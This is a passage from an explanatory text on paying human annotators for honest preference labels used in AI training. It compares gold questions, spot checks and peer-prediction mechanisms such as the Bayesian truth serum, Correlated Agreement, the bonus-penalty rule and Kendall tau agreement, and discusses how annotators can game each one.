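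The advantage depends on why people disagree. If they have different but stable tastes, each will match her own earlier answer, and repeats work well. If everyone makes fresh mistakes on each reading, a labeller who is right 80% of the time will agree with herself only 68% of the time, and repeats are no better than the expert. Liu and colleagues assumed values for δ rather than measuring it. Their simulations of pay used 0.02, which means that a careful annotator contradicts herself once in 100 repeats. Some PRISM users gave the same greeting wildly varying scores, which suggests that this rate is too optimistic for content on which people have no settled view.

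A more serious problem is that real careless annotators can follow a rule instead of flipping a coin, as they do in the model. Someone who always picks the longer answer makes the same choice on every repeat, while the careful reader in the example does so on 90% of them. A consistency bonus would pay the rule-follower more, for almost no effort. Annotators can also remember or write down their earlier choices, and a chatbot will often repeat its answer.

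Some of these tricks have partial remedies. Swapping the order of the two answers on the second showing catches people who always choose the one on the left. Leaving a week between showings makes it harder to repeat an answer from memory, though it also gives honest people time to change their minds. No such adjustment catches a labeller who prefers longer answers. Repeats are therefore a cheap way to find people who click at random, but a poor basis for a large bonus.

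### When contributors recognise the checks

Gold questions stop working if contributors can tell which ones they are. In the labelling example, a contributor who recognises them can read only those and guess the rest. Her effort falls from 20 cents per item to an average of 2 cents, and her bonus doesn't change. The developer sees 80% accuracy on the gold questions and has no sign that the other nine-tenths of her labels are random guesses.

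*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers notice and flag gold questions when a small pool makes them repeat. Checco and colleagues showed how workers could automate this. Each worker installs a browser plug-in that turns every question into a short code and sends it to a shared server, which counts how often each question appears. Gold questions appear more often because the developer has few of them and shows them to many people, so they can be detected without knowing any answers.

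A CrowdFlower job with default settings might have 100 gold questions and 2,000 ordinary questions, with each ordinary question shown to three workers. After 50 workers have each taken the quiz and completed one page, the average gold question has appeared between five and six times, while no ordinary question can appear more than three times. Slightly rewording a gold question doesn't hide it, because similar texts have similar fingerprints.

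Checco and colleagues simulated the attack on records of two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that every worker used the plug-in and spent time only on the questions it flagged. In the larger job, which had 230 workers and 4.3% gold questions, workers could skip about half of their questions once the server had enough data. Under some settings in the smaller job, workers could skip eight in ten. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the 70% pass mark throughout.

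These results describe what a fully organised workforce could do. A follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020), adds that workers would save almost no time if only a tenth of them took part. It also reports an experiment in which 244 workers sorted product reviews, some with a plug-in that marked the gold questions and some without. Those who had every gold question marked spent longer on them but didn't neglect the others. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers without the plug-in, and they took about as long overall. When the plug-in missed a third of the gold questions and couldn't classify another third with confidence, people worked much as they did without it.

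Checco and colleagues suggest that these workers may have felt less anxious about hidden checks. But the researchers had supplied the plug-in and explained it in the instructions, so the workers knew that the employer expected them to use it. The jobs were also short. People who install such a tool themselves to earn more per hour may well behave more like the simulation.

Most defences cost money or penalise honest workers. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job, and showing the least-used gold questions first made no significant difference in their simulation. Flagging people who rush through ordinary items would also penalise fast, competent workers, and cheats can hide their speed by running several tasks at once. Keeping the same workers for longer is more promising. Each worker sees a given gold question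 only once, so a small, stable group produces fewer repeats to count, and experienced workers also tend to do better work.

A developer can also use a program to generate new gold questions, for example by planting an error in one copy of a good answer and asking which copy is better. Subtle errors would make these questions harder, which also helps with the skimming problem. The questions must differ enough in wording to produce different fingerprints, which takes careful design.

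Spot checks after submission avoid the problem, because the developer picks the items to check only once the answers are in, so there is no fixed set to recognise. A proof covered later shows that spot checks can beat peer prediction. However, they need a steady supply of expert time. If an expert judgment costs $2, checking one comparison in ten adds 20 cents to the cost of each comparison, as much as the labeller's own effort costs.

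## Paying for agreement with other contributors when no answer is known

Gold questions and spot checks need someone who can supply the right answer. A developer without such a person can still use peer prediction, which pays contributors according to how their reports relate to each other. Peer prediction assumes that contributors care about their pay and not about how the model turns out, so it offers no protection against someone who wants to steer the model.

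### Plain agreement pay

The simplest version, output agreement, pays a bonus whenever two contributors give the same report on an item. In the labelling example, two careful readers are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree with probability 0.68. A guesser agrees with a careful reader half the time. Reading is worthwhile if the bonus B satisfies

B × (0.68 − 0.50) ≥ $0.20,

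so B must be at least $1.11. The 18-point gap is the same as for a spot check by an expert who is right 80% of the time, but here every item can count towards pay.

If each agreement pays $1.11, two careful readers each earn an average of 76 cents per comparison, or 56 cents after subtracting 20 cents for the effort of reading. Two people who always choose the first answer agree every time, so each keeps the full $1.11. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which nobody examines the items.

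Paying for agreement also fails when one report is rare. Suppose contributors check answers for harm, 10% of the answers are harmful, and a careful reader judges any answer correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 answers, she will see harm in 8 of the 10 harmful ones and, by mistake, in 18 of the 90 safe ones. When she sees harm, the chance that another careful reader would report it too is only 38%. She is therefore more likely to be paid if she calls the answer safe, even if everyone else is honest, and the developer loses the reports of harm it most wanted.

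### Treating a report as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved the problem of rare reports and gave peer prediction its name. Under their method, the developer converts each report into a forecast of what another contributor, the peer, will report, and pays for the accuracy of that forecast. The payment uses a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives a forecaster her highest expected score when the forecast matches her real belief. With the logarithmic rule, the payment is

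α × ln g(peer's report | own report) + k,

where g is the probability of the peer's report given the contributor's own, α sets the size of the stakes and k is a constant.

In the harm example, the developer converts "harmful" into a forecast that the peer will report harm with probability 0.38, and "safe" into a forecast of 0.22. A contributor who saw harm believes this probability is 0.38. Before scaling, she expects a score of −0.67 if she reports the harm and −0.74 if she hides it. A contributor who saw no harm expects −0.52 for an honest report and −0.59 for a false report of harm. Neither contributor has to calculate anything if she trusts the developer's arithmetic and expects her peer to be honest.

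Changing k or raising α doesn't affect which report pays best. A 2004 draft of the paper proves that some α is always large enough to cover the cost of effort, but it can be very large. In the harm example, someone who says "safe" without reading does almost as well as a careful reader, so α has to be about $10.60 to make 20 cents' worth of reading worthwhile. If the developer then sets k so that careful readers earn 20 cents on average, an honest reader will sometimes owe about $10 for a single label.

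Other rules use the same knowledge but cost less. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) compares several mechanisms, including the Peer Truth Serum, which pays for agreement in inverse proportion to how common the report is. In the harm example, it could pay $4.57 when two contributors agree on "harmful" and $1.61 when they agree on "safe". A careful reader would earn $1.39 on average, 20 cents more than someone who gives the same answer every time, and no contributor would owe money.

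Both rules require the developer to know in advance how common each report is (the prior). For the logarithmic rule, the developer must also know how strongly one contributor's signal predicts another's. Suppose the developer assumes that 10% of answers are harmful when the real figure is 4%. Under the logarithmic rule, a contributor who knows the real figure and sees harm will expect a higher payment for reporting "safe" than for reporting "harmful". To estimate these rates, the developer needs earlier labels that it trusts.

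A known prior doesn't remove the uninformative equilibrium either. In the labelling example, the two reports are equally common, so the scoring rule pays one amount for agreement and a lower amount for disagreement, which is the same as simply paying for agreement. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) proved that the method has between seven and nine equilibria when there are two possible reports. In their restaurant review example, customers get an average score of about 0.52 if they report honestly and 0.715 if they all claim to be satisfied.

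One way to discourage contributors from always giving the same answer is to choose the scoring rule carefully and fine each contributor whenever all the others give the same report. A contributor's own report can't affect her fine, so the fine doesn't change what she should say, but a group that always gives the same answer now does badly. The remedy works only if one of the two possible reports is known to be more common and honest people are rarely unanimous. In one example, making unanimity rare enough could take 30 contributors per item, ten times as many as when a developer buys three labels per item.

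Evidence is mixed on whether real people find these equilibria. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and colleagues on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in which participants were honest more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. But the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) mentions another study in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to cause trouble. Participants in that study could choose from many possible reports, which makes it harder to settle on the same one.

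### Asking contributors to predict each other's answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the developer to know the prior. Each contributor gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. If she gives answer k, her score is

ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j),

where x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, y_k is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for that share, and p_j is her own prediction for answer j. The first part pays for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second part is a scoring rule for her predictions, and it is highest when they match the actual shares.

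The method works because people reasonably treat their own view as evidence about other people's. In the harm example, readers who see harm predict that 38% of the others will report it, and readers who don't see harm predict 22%. If the answer is harmful, about 80% of a large group will report harm, against an average prediction of 34%. A report of "harmful" then scores ln(0.80/0.34), or about 0.85, and a report of "safe" scores −1.17. If the answer is safe, "harmful" scores −0.19 and "safe" scores 0.07. A reader who saw harm thinks there is a 31% chance that the answer is harmful, so she expects to score 0.13 if she reports what she saw and −0.31 if she reports "safe" instead.

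The Bayesian truth serum treats people with minority views better than agreement pay does. If 30% of people hold a view and the average prediction was that 20% would, those who hold it earn more than the majority. The serum could therefore be useful for collecting opinions, but it still pays two sincere people different amounts for having different tastes. Equal pay avoids this.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests of the method on people. Participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items didn't exist. The scores heavily penalised claims to recognise invented items, and paying people according to their scores led to more truthful answers. This is good evidence that the serum can discourage exaggeration, but recognising a name takes much less work than comparing two long answers.

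The main obstacle for alignment data is the number of people needed. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, point out that Prelec's analysis assumes an unlimited number of respondents, and that other equilibria may pay as much as honesty. Later versions work with small groups but still require predictions. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because forms for reporting beliefs are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities. A labeller who judges hundreds of items a day would have to make a prediction for each.

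### Subtracting agreement across different items

Contributors to alignment datasets usually judge many items, so the developer can also compare one person's report on an item with another person's report on an unrelated item. This helps detect agreement that doesn't depend on what the items say. Two people who always choose the first answer will agree whether or not their reports are about the same item, while careful readers will agree more often when they are.

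Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh built a payment rule on this idea in 2013. Shnayder and colleagues restate it and give a shorter proof. The developer picks an item A that both people judged, an item B that the contributor judged and a different item C that her peer judged. Her score is

(1 if their reports on A match) − (1 if her report on B matches her peer's report on C).

The labelling example gives these averages:

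| What the two people do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One reads, the other guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always choose the first answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both read and report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both read, one reports the opposite | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

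If each point is worth $1.11, a careful reader earns an average of 20 cents per comparison, which just covers her effort. Plain agreement pay gives the same incentive to read but costs 76 cents per comparison, because it also pays for agreement by chance. The 20-cent figure assumes that every item is used as the shared item A. If only one item in three is, each point must be worth $3.33 to cover the effort of reading all three.

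Individual scores vary a lot. A careful reader scores 1 on 34% of occasions, 0 on 50% and −1 on 16%. The developer should therefore total the scores over many items before paying, and may need to add some base pay.

The rule costs more when one kind of report is rare. In the harm example, honest readers again agree on 68% of shared items, but they also agree on 61.5% of unrelated pairs, because most reports are "safe". The average score falls to 0.065, so the value of a point has to rise to about $3.09. However, someone who labels everything safe no longer gains, because her average score is zero.

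The rule works with as few as two people and three items, and the developer doesn't need to know the prior. But contributors mustn't know which items are shared, and the items must look alike before anyone reads them. Otherwise, two people could agree by following a visible cue, such as which answer is longer.

Honest reporting still depends on what other contributors do. If a contributor's peers all guess, she scores zero on average whether she reads or not, so guessing remains an equilibrium, though no longer the best-paid one. If half of her potential peers guess, her average score for careful reading drops to 0.09, and a point has to be worth $2.22 to keep her reading. A developer who expects some guessers should pay more per point than the theoretical minimum.

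### Why everyone could flip their answers

The table shows that two contributors who read carefully and then both report the opposite of what they believe earn as much as two honest contributors. Theorists call this a relabelling equilibrium, because the contributors have in effect swapped the names of the two answers. A contributor who flips alone loses money, but once everyone flips, nobody gains by returning to honest reporting alone.

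Kong and Schoenebeck proved that a mechanism with no information about the prior can't always pay strictly more for honest reports than for reports relabelled in a given way, such as by swapping "harmful" and "harmless". Suppose readers see harm in 26% of the answers in dataset A and 74% of those in dataset B, and the datasets are otherwise mirror images. Honest reports on A then look exactly like swapped reports on B, so the two must earn the same. Likewise, honest reports on B must earn the same as swapped reports on A. If honesty paid more than swapping on A, it would therefore pay less than swapping on B.

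A developer who knows that harm is rare can tell whether contributors are all answering honestly or all flipping their answers, and Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett use this kind of knowledge to pay more for honest answers. In the labelling example, the first answer is better exactly half the time, so knowing that rate doesn't help. A few gold questions would, because honest readers get about 80% of them right and flippers about 20%. Flipping is probably a minor worry, since everyone would have to do the reading and coordinate a lie for no extra money.

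Theorists therefore accept relabelling as an exception. They call a mechanism strongly truthful if everyone earns strictly more on average by all reporting honestly than under any other combination of strategies, except when everyone uses the same relabelling. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule has this property when there are two possible answers and seeing one makes it more likely that a peer saw the same one.

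### More than two possible reports

With three or more options, the rule can reward people for blurring their answers. Suppose contributors rate answers as safe, borderline or harmful, and see these in 40%, 20% and 40% of cases. Shnayder and colleagues describe how such signals go together with a Delta matrix, whose entries are

Δ(i, j) = P(one person sees i and the other sees j) − P(i) × P(j).

A positive entry means that the two signals occur together on the same item more often than they would on unrelated items. The matrix might look like this:

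| | Safe | Borderline | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.14 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Borderline | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Harmful | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest contributors earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.24. If they all report "harmful" whenever they see a borderline answer, they also earn the two entries of 0.02, for a total of 0.28. The developer can then no longer tell borderline answers from harmful ones.

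Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement mechanism removes this temptation by changing what counts as a match. Two reports match if their entry in the Delta matrix is positive, so "borderline" and "harmful" match here. The score is still matches on a shared item minus matches across different items. Honest people now earn the sum of the positive entries, 0.28, and no strategy can earn more. Every row and column of the matrix adds up to zero, so someone whose reports don't depend on what she read earns zero on average.

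Honesty isn't always the only strategy that earns the highest payment. In this example, people who report every borderline answer as harmful also earn 0.28, because the mechanism treats the two reports identically. Shnayder and colleagues call the guarantee informed truthfulness, meaning that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and any combination in which someone reports without examining the items pays strictly less. The mechanism therefore rewards reading the items but may not reward distinguishing between two similar categories. Shnayder and colleagues also prove that for some sets of signals, no scoring of this kind could be strongly truthful, even if the developer knew the whole Delta matrix.

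How often this matters depends on the task. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades from peer grading of 104 questions in 17 online courses. The simpler rule requires that when one student gives a grade, a peer becomes less likely to give each of the other grades. This held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Peers tend to give neighbouring grades to the same work, and they probably would in ratings of helpfulness or harm too. Correlated Agreement was strongly truthful on roughly half of the questions. These results assume the students graded honestly, which nobody had checked.

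A developer who doesn't know which entries of the matrix are positive can estimate them from the reports. The developer splits the items into two halves and uses the matrix estimated from each half to score the other, so no report affects the matrix used to score it. Contributors can't gain much by distorting the estimate, because honest reports scored with the true matrix already earn the maximum. But the number of items needed grows with the cube of the number of options, so a ten-point scale would need far more data than a three-point one. Full rankings and written feedback need other methods, which the next section covers.

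### When pay doesn't rise evenly with the score

The guarantees so far concern average scores. They apply to pay only if each extra point is worth the same amount to the contributor, which isn't true when contributors must reach a pass mark or when they dislike risk.

A two-item version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, based on an example by Zhang and colleagues, shows how a bonus can reward contributors who ignore the items. Two people judge the same two items. For each item, a contributor gains a point if her report matches her peer's on that item and loses one if it matches her peer's on the other item. Suppose the developer pays a bonus to everyone whose total is zero or higher. A careful reader in the labelling example will finish below zero about one time in twenty, even if her peer is honest. Someone who always chooses the first answer will always finish at zero and get the bonus, because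 each time her peer chooses that answer, she gains one point and loses another. A higher cutoff would exclude her, but contributors who dislike risk might still prefer her strategy if base pay were generous.

Very high cutoffs cause the opposite problem. Under the Peer Truth Serum, the largest payment in the harm example goes to people who agree on "harmful". An honest reader has a 10% chance of receiving it on any item, while someone who labels everything harmful has a 26% chance. The person who labels everything harmful earns less on average, but is more likely to get a bonus if only the largest payments count towards it.

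Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, stochastic dominance. For every possible cutoff t, and assuming that the peer is honest, it requires

P(honest score ≥ t) ≥ P(score under any other strategy ≥ t).

If this property holds, honesty is a best choice under any payment that never falls as the score rises, including a fixed amount for reaching a pass mark, whatever the contributor's attitude to risk. Plain agreement pay has the property when a contributor's peer is more likely to share her signal than to have any other, as in the labelling example. It doesn't have the property in the harm example.

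A developer can give any truthful mechanism with bounded scores this property by using each contributor's score to set her chance of winning a fixed prize in a lottery. A score 70% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest gives her a 70% chance. Only her average score then affects her chance of winning, but the random draw hides most of the information about her effort. When the score is plain agreement over 100 items, the lottery makes the result ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to random variation. Holding a separate lottery for each small group of items recovers some of that sensitivity.

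For reports with two options, Zhang and colleagues propose enforced agreement, which needs no lottery. The developer decides beforehand how many reports of each kind to count. In the harm example, it might count 26 "harmful" and 74 "safe" reports out of every 100. If a contributor reports harm only 20 times, the developer picks six of her "safe" reports at random and switches them to "harmful". It then pays for plain agreement with her peer. The developer needs the switches only to calculate pay, so the dataset can keep her original answers.

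Under ordinary agreement pay, someone who labels all 100 answers safe matches an honest peer about 74 times, compared with 68 for a careful reader. Under enforced agreement, the developer switches 26 of the all-safe labels to unsafe at random to meet a target count, which lowers the matches to about 62. The careful reader gets about 67, because her counts are usually close to the target and few of her labels need switching.

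A contributor can't gain by lying, because the totals are fixed. Each effective lie counts one answer she thought safe as harmful and one she thought harmful as safe. Together, those two answers average 1.17 matches with an honest peer if she reports them honestly, and 0.83 if they are swapped. Every lie replaces likelier matches with less likely ones, which lowers her chance of reaching any cutoff. This holds for any target the developer chooses, as long as each signal is more likely when the peer has seen it too, so the developer doesn't need to know the prior.

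Zhang and colleagues tested the cost in a simulation based on real judgments of whether chemical compounds were suitable to synthesise. Fifty simulated contributors each judged 50 of 500 items, and everyone who scored above a cutoff got a bonus. Enforced agreement, particularly with targets set to the real frequencies, produced the same effort for less money than the other mechanisms. Its advantage over schemes that paid in proportion to the score grew as the desired effort rose. The simulated contributors responded perfectly to their incentives, so the result doesn't show how people would react to a rule that switches some of their answers.

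With three possible reports, enforced agreement keeps its full guarantee only under a restrictive assumption about how signals are correlated, so it suits yes-or-no labels better than rating scales. Stochastic dominance also doesn't cover bonuses for rank, such as a prize for the top tenth of contributors, because contributors' scores depend on each other's reports, and a lie that lowers a contributor's own score may lower rivals' scores by more.

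## Paying for honest comparisons, rankings and written feedback

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts agreement across different items, which works as intended only if those items are unrelated. Preference comparisons are often related. For example, a developer can generate three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, and ask contributors to compare each pair. If A beats B and B beats C, then A will probably beat C too, so each result helps predict the others.

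Suppose the true order of the three answers is random and careful readers get each comparison right with probability 0.8, as in the labelling example. Someone who prefers A to B has some evidence that B is weak, so she expects another reader to prefer C to B with probability 0.56, rather than the 0.5 for an unrelated pair. Her average score is 0.18 when the developer subtracts an unrelated comparison. It falls to 0.12 if the developer treats the comparison of C with B as unrelated and subtracts that instead, and rises to 0.24 if the developer subtracts a comparison of C with A.

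A developer can avoid this by taking every pair from a different prompt. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) instead uses the links between comparisons to check them, so no two contributors have to judge the same pair.

### Checking a comparison against its neighbours

Their bonus-penalty rule involves three people. Contributor i compares A with B, contributor j compares C with B, and contributor k compares C with A. Each report s is 1 if the contributor prefers the first-named answer and −1 if she prefers the second. Contributor i's score is

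s_i s_j − s_i s_k.

Each product is 1 when the two reports match and −1 when they differ, so the score is 2, 0 or −2. If i thinks A is better than B, she should think that C has a better chance of beating B than of beating A. Her honest report is therefore more likely to match j's than k's.

The rule effectively tests for cycles. If the other two reports place C between A and B, they imply an order for A and B. Contributor i earns 2 points for reporting that order and loses 2 for reporting the opposite, which would create a cycle such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If C beats both A and B or loses to both, the other two reports imply no order for A and B, and she scores zero.

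The 0.56 comes from averaging over the possible true orders. Two-thirds of the time, B is the best or the worst of the three, so A and C either both beat it or both lose to it, and two honest readers match with probability 0.68. In the remaining third, B is in the middle, and the two readers match with probability 0.32. The same reasoning gives 0.44 for contributor k.

| What the contributors do | Chance that i matches j | Chance that i matches k | i's average score |
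|---|---|---|---|
| All read and report honestly | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Only i reports the opposite | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| Only i guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All always pick the first-named answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All report the opposite | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

If reading a comparison takes 20 cents' worth of effort, a point has to be worth about 83 cents to cover it. A careful reader then gains $1.67 on 28% of comparisons, loses $1.67 on 16% and gets nothing on the rest. Over 100 comparisons she averages $20, give or take about $11. Chen and colleagues suggest adding one point to each payment so that nobody owes money, but the lowest score is −2, so two points are needed. Adding two points would cost $1.67 per comparison, more than eight times the value of the effort.

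The developer also needs to choose pairs so that, for each one, other contributors have compared both answers with the same third answer. The six possible comparisons among four answers to the same prompt meet this requirement. Chen and colleagues show how to add the missing comparisons to any list of pairs, which makes the list at most six times as long.

### When the bonus-penalty rule rewards honesty

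The rule works if the three contributors' signals satisfy a condition that Chen and colleagues call uniform dominance. Whichever answer i prefers, j's signal must be more likely than k's to match hers:

P(S_j = 1 | S_i = 1) > P(S_k = 1 | S_i = 1), and
P(S_j = −1 | S_i = −1) > P(S_k = −1 | S_i = −1).

Developers can't observe signals, but they can ask whether the comparisons are likely to have a more familiar property, strong stochastic transitivity. This property requires that if readers usually prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C more often than they prefer A to B or B to C. The Bradley-Terry formula behind reward models always has this property. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, the probability is 0.73 that a reader prefers A to B, 0.73 that they prefer B to C, and 0.88 that they prefer A to C. Chen and colleagues prove that strong stochastic transitivity guarantees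 uniform dominance, provided that nobody has a reason to favour any answer before reading them. The property isn't necessary, because uniform dominance holds in the worked case even though A beats C no more often than it beats B.

Weaker transitivity isn't enough. Suppose readers choose correctly 90% of the time between neighbours in the true order but only 60% of the time between the best and the worst. An honest reader would match j 45% of the time and k 55% of the time, and would lose 0.21 points on average. This might happen if B is a slightly damaged copy of A, and C is a copy of B with slight damage of a different kind, but A and C differ so much in style that readers struggle to compare them.

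The theorem shows that, under uniform dominance, a contributor does strictly best by being honest if the others are honest. Honesty also pays more than any other symmetric equilibrium (one in which everyone follows the same strategy), except the one in which everyone reports the opposite of their honest answer. The theorem doesn't exclude better-paid equilibria in which contributors follow different strategies. Chen and colleagues think these would take too much coordination to arise naturally, which is plausible for strangers on a crowdsourcing platform but less so for a team that shares a group chat.

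The theorem also assumes that contributors can base their reports only on their opinion of the answers. If everyone picks the longer answer instead, their reports never form a cycle, and each contributor earns 2 points whenever C's length falls between those of the other two. That happens a third of the time, so contributors average 0.67 points, nearly three times what honest readers earn. The next section covers defences against such shortcuts. Someone whose preferences are opposite to her peers' can also gain by misreporting them.

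No simple change to the formula would remove these limits. Chen and colleagues prove that if a payment makes honesty strictly best whenever uniform dominance holds, it must be a positive multiple of the bonus-penalty score, plus an amount that the contributor's own report can't affect.

Their model leaves out the effort of reading, which the 83-cent calculation above adds. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, a 2025 workshop paper by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, proposes a model of pairwise feedback in which annotators choose both how hard to work and whether to be truthful. Their mechanism, Acyclic Peer Agreement, is meant to satisfy three properties, which concern uninformed equilibria, truthful reporting and effort. They write in the abstract only that they "hope to prove" this, so a developer shouldn't rely on it yet.

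### Rankings of several answers

Contributors who have read four answers to a prompt can rank all of them, which gives the developer six comparisons at once. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay for rankings by plain agreement. For every pair of answers, a contributor gains a point if a peer put the two in the same order and loses a point otherwise. With M answers, her score against one peer is

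M(M − 1)/2 − 2d,

where d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, known as the Kendall tau distance.

Paying for plain agreement failed in the harm example because one report was rare. In a comparison, neither report is rare if neither answer is favoured before anyone reads them. A contributor who thinks A is better than B can then do no better than guess that her peer thinks so too.

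This argument needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, which Chen and colleagues call stochastic order consistency. If we swap a contributor's impressions of two answers and leave her other impressions unchanged, the version in which the better answer made the better impression must be at least as likely as the other. The standard statistical models of ranking satisfy this, including the one that extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings. Contributors can also differ in accuracy, which the bonus-penalty model doesn't allow. But the assumption can fail when wild misjudgments are common, even if strong stochastic transitivity holds.

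If the assumption holds, the Kendall tau rule has the stochastic dominance property from the previous section, so honesty is the best choice even for contributors who dislike risk or must reach a pass mark. The table shows an example with three answers, where readers correctly order neighbouring answers in the true ranking two-thirds of the time, and the best and worst answers 76% of the time. It gives the chance that an honest peer agrees with a contributor on a given number of pairs.

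| Pairs on which the peer agrees | Honest ranking | Honest ranking with the top two swapped | Ranking made without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 24% | 19% | 17% |
| At least two | 62% | 56% | 50% |
| At least one | 89% | 86% | 83% |

The proof relies on the fact that an annotator can turn a dishonest ranking into her honest one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring answers that she believes are in the wrong order. Each swap changes her report on only one pair, and a peer is more likely to agree with the corrected order than with the false one. Each swap therefore raises her chance of reaching any given score or leaves it unchanged.

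Contributors could still agree perfectly by all reporting the order in which the answers appear on the screen. Chen and colleagues recommend shuffling the answers separately for each contributor, and perhaps rephrasing them, so that people have no common numbering to coordinate on. They prove that honesty then pays more than any other strategy, except everyone reversing their rankings. But shuffling can't hide length or other visible features. Chen and colleagues say their largest limitation is assuming stochastic order consistency, which might not always hold, for example if contributors coordinate on such "cheap signals".

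The Kendall tau rule also requires more overlapping work. Under the bonus-penalty rule, three people can check each other while judging three different pairs. The Kendall tau rule can score a pair only if a peer ranked the same two answers. If each contributor ranks a random four of ten answers to a prompt, then on average fewer than one of her six pairs will also appear in a given peer's ranking. The developer can give contributors sets that overlap more, but then pays for the same comparisons several times, although this also makes the labels more reliable.

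When contributors rank different sets of answers, the developer should score each contributor against one randomly chosen peer rather than adding up scores from several. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a contributor ranks answers 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Alice has accurately compared 1 with 2, Charlie has accurately compared 1 with 3, and Bob has compared 2 with 3 almost at random. If the contributor is wrong about answer 1, she disagrees with both Alice and Charlie. She can reduce the risk of getting the lowest total by moving answer 1 to second place, which makes it less likely that both will contradict her. She can't hedge this way when she is scored against a single random peer.

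Contributors don't have to supply complete rankings. The guarantee also covers a list of the best three answers, or tiers such as "accept", "borderline" and "reject", as long as the developer fixes the number of answers in each tier beforehand.

### Tests on sushi rankings

Both papers tested their rules on a Japanese dataset in which 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi. The researchers treated these rankings as honest and calculated what people would have earned.

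The main test of the bonus-penalty rule used 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had grown up in the same part of Japan and had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. For each woman, the researchers drew three kinds of sushi and two other participants at random, took the three comparisons from the rankings and calculated her score. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The women averaged 0.137 points, and 76.3% of them had a positive average. When random reports replaced everyone's comparisons, only about half had a positive average. A woman who reported at random while the others stayed honest would also have scored lower than if she had reported honestly.

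The choice of group made little difference. All 5,000 people together averaged 0.138 points, and 78.5% had a positive average. In six smaller groups defined by sex, age and region, including the main one, that share ranged from 69.6% to 84.2%. Under the rule, most people in the main group had a positive average even though only 69% of the possible sushi triples satisfied strong transitivity there.

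Nearly a quarter of the 249 women would still have earned nothing or lost points for an honest ranking. Some of them were unlucky, because an average over 100 draws has a random error of roughly 0.13 points, about as large as the average score. The rest probably have unusual tastes, which would have lost them money.

For the Kendall tau rule, Chen and colleagues ran 600 trials, each with 25 people's rankings of all ten kinds of sushi. They compared scores for the real rankings with scores when everyone ranked at random and when only one of the 25 did. The real rankings scored higher overall, but not at every cutoff, which the theory would require. They did score higher at every cutoff in simulated data that satisfied the theory's assumptions. The researchers also swapped neighbouring items in one person's ranking, from one swap up to 45, and her average score fell as the number of swaps rose.

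In further simulations with larger numbers of items to rank, the Kendall tau score was more sensitive to a contributor's accuracy, relative to the score's random variation, than six other scores were. The six included the bonus-penalty rule, but the researchers applied it to pairs sampled from full rankings rather than in the sparse setting that suits it best.

Sushi rankings differ from judgments of model answers because people know which sushi they like without reading anything, and they can't be wrong about it. A contributor who compares two long answers has to work to form an opinion and may be tempted to choose by length instead. Nobody in the dataset earned money under either rule, so these tests show that real preferences are similar enough for honest reports to score well, but they don't show that the payments would make anyone report more honestly.

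### Paying for written feedback

Written feedback can't match word for word, so the rules above don't apply to it directly. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, return to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method, in which the developer turns each report into a forecast of a peer's report. That method needs to know how reports go together, and a language model already has a rough idea of how one text bears on another. The contributor's score is

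log P(peer's text | contributor's text),

where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the peer's text after reading the contributor's. The developer can subtract log P(peer's text), the score without any help from the contributor, because she can't influence it.

Suppose a contributor and a peer both review a chatbot's medical answer, and the peer writes that the dose is too high for children. The language model might assign that remark a probability of 1 in 1,000 on its own, and 1 in 50 when given the contributor's review, which also criticises the children's dose. The probability is 20 times higher, so the contributor scores ln 20, or about 3 points. If she had written "Good answer overall", the probability would hardly have changed, and she would have scored about zero.

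A reviewer could earn some points just by restating what the item is about. In a second version of the rule, the language model also reads a synopsis of the item, such as a research paper's abstract, before making either prediction. Repeating the synopsis then doesn't improve the prediction, so superficial reviews earn little more than empty ones.

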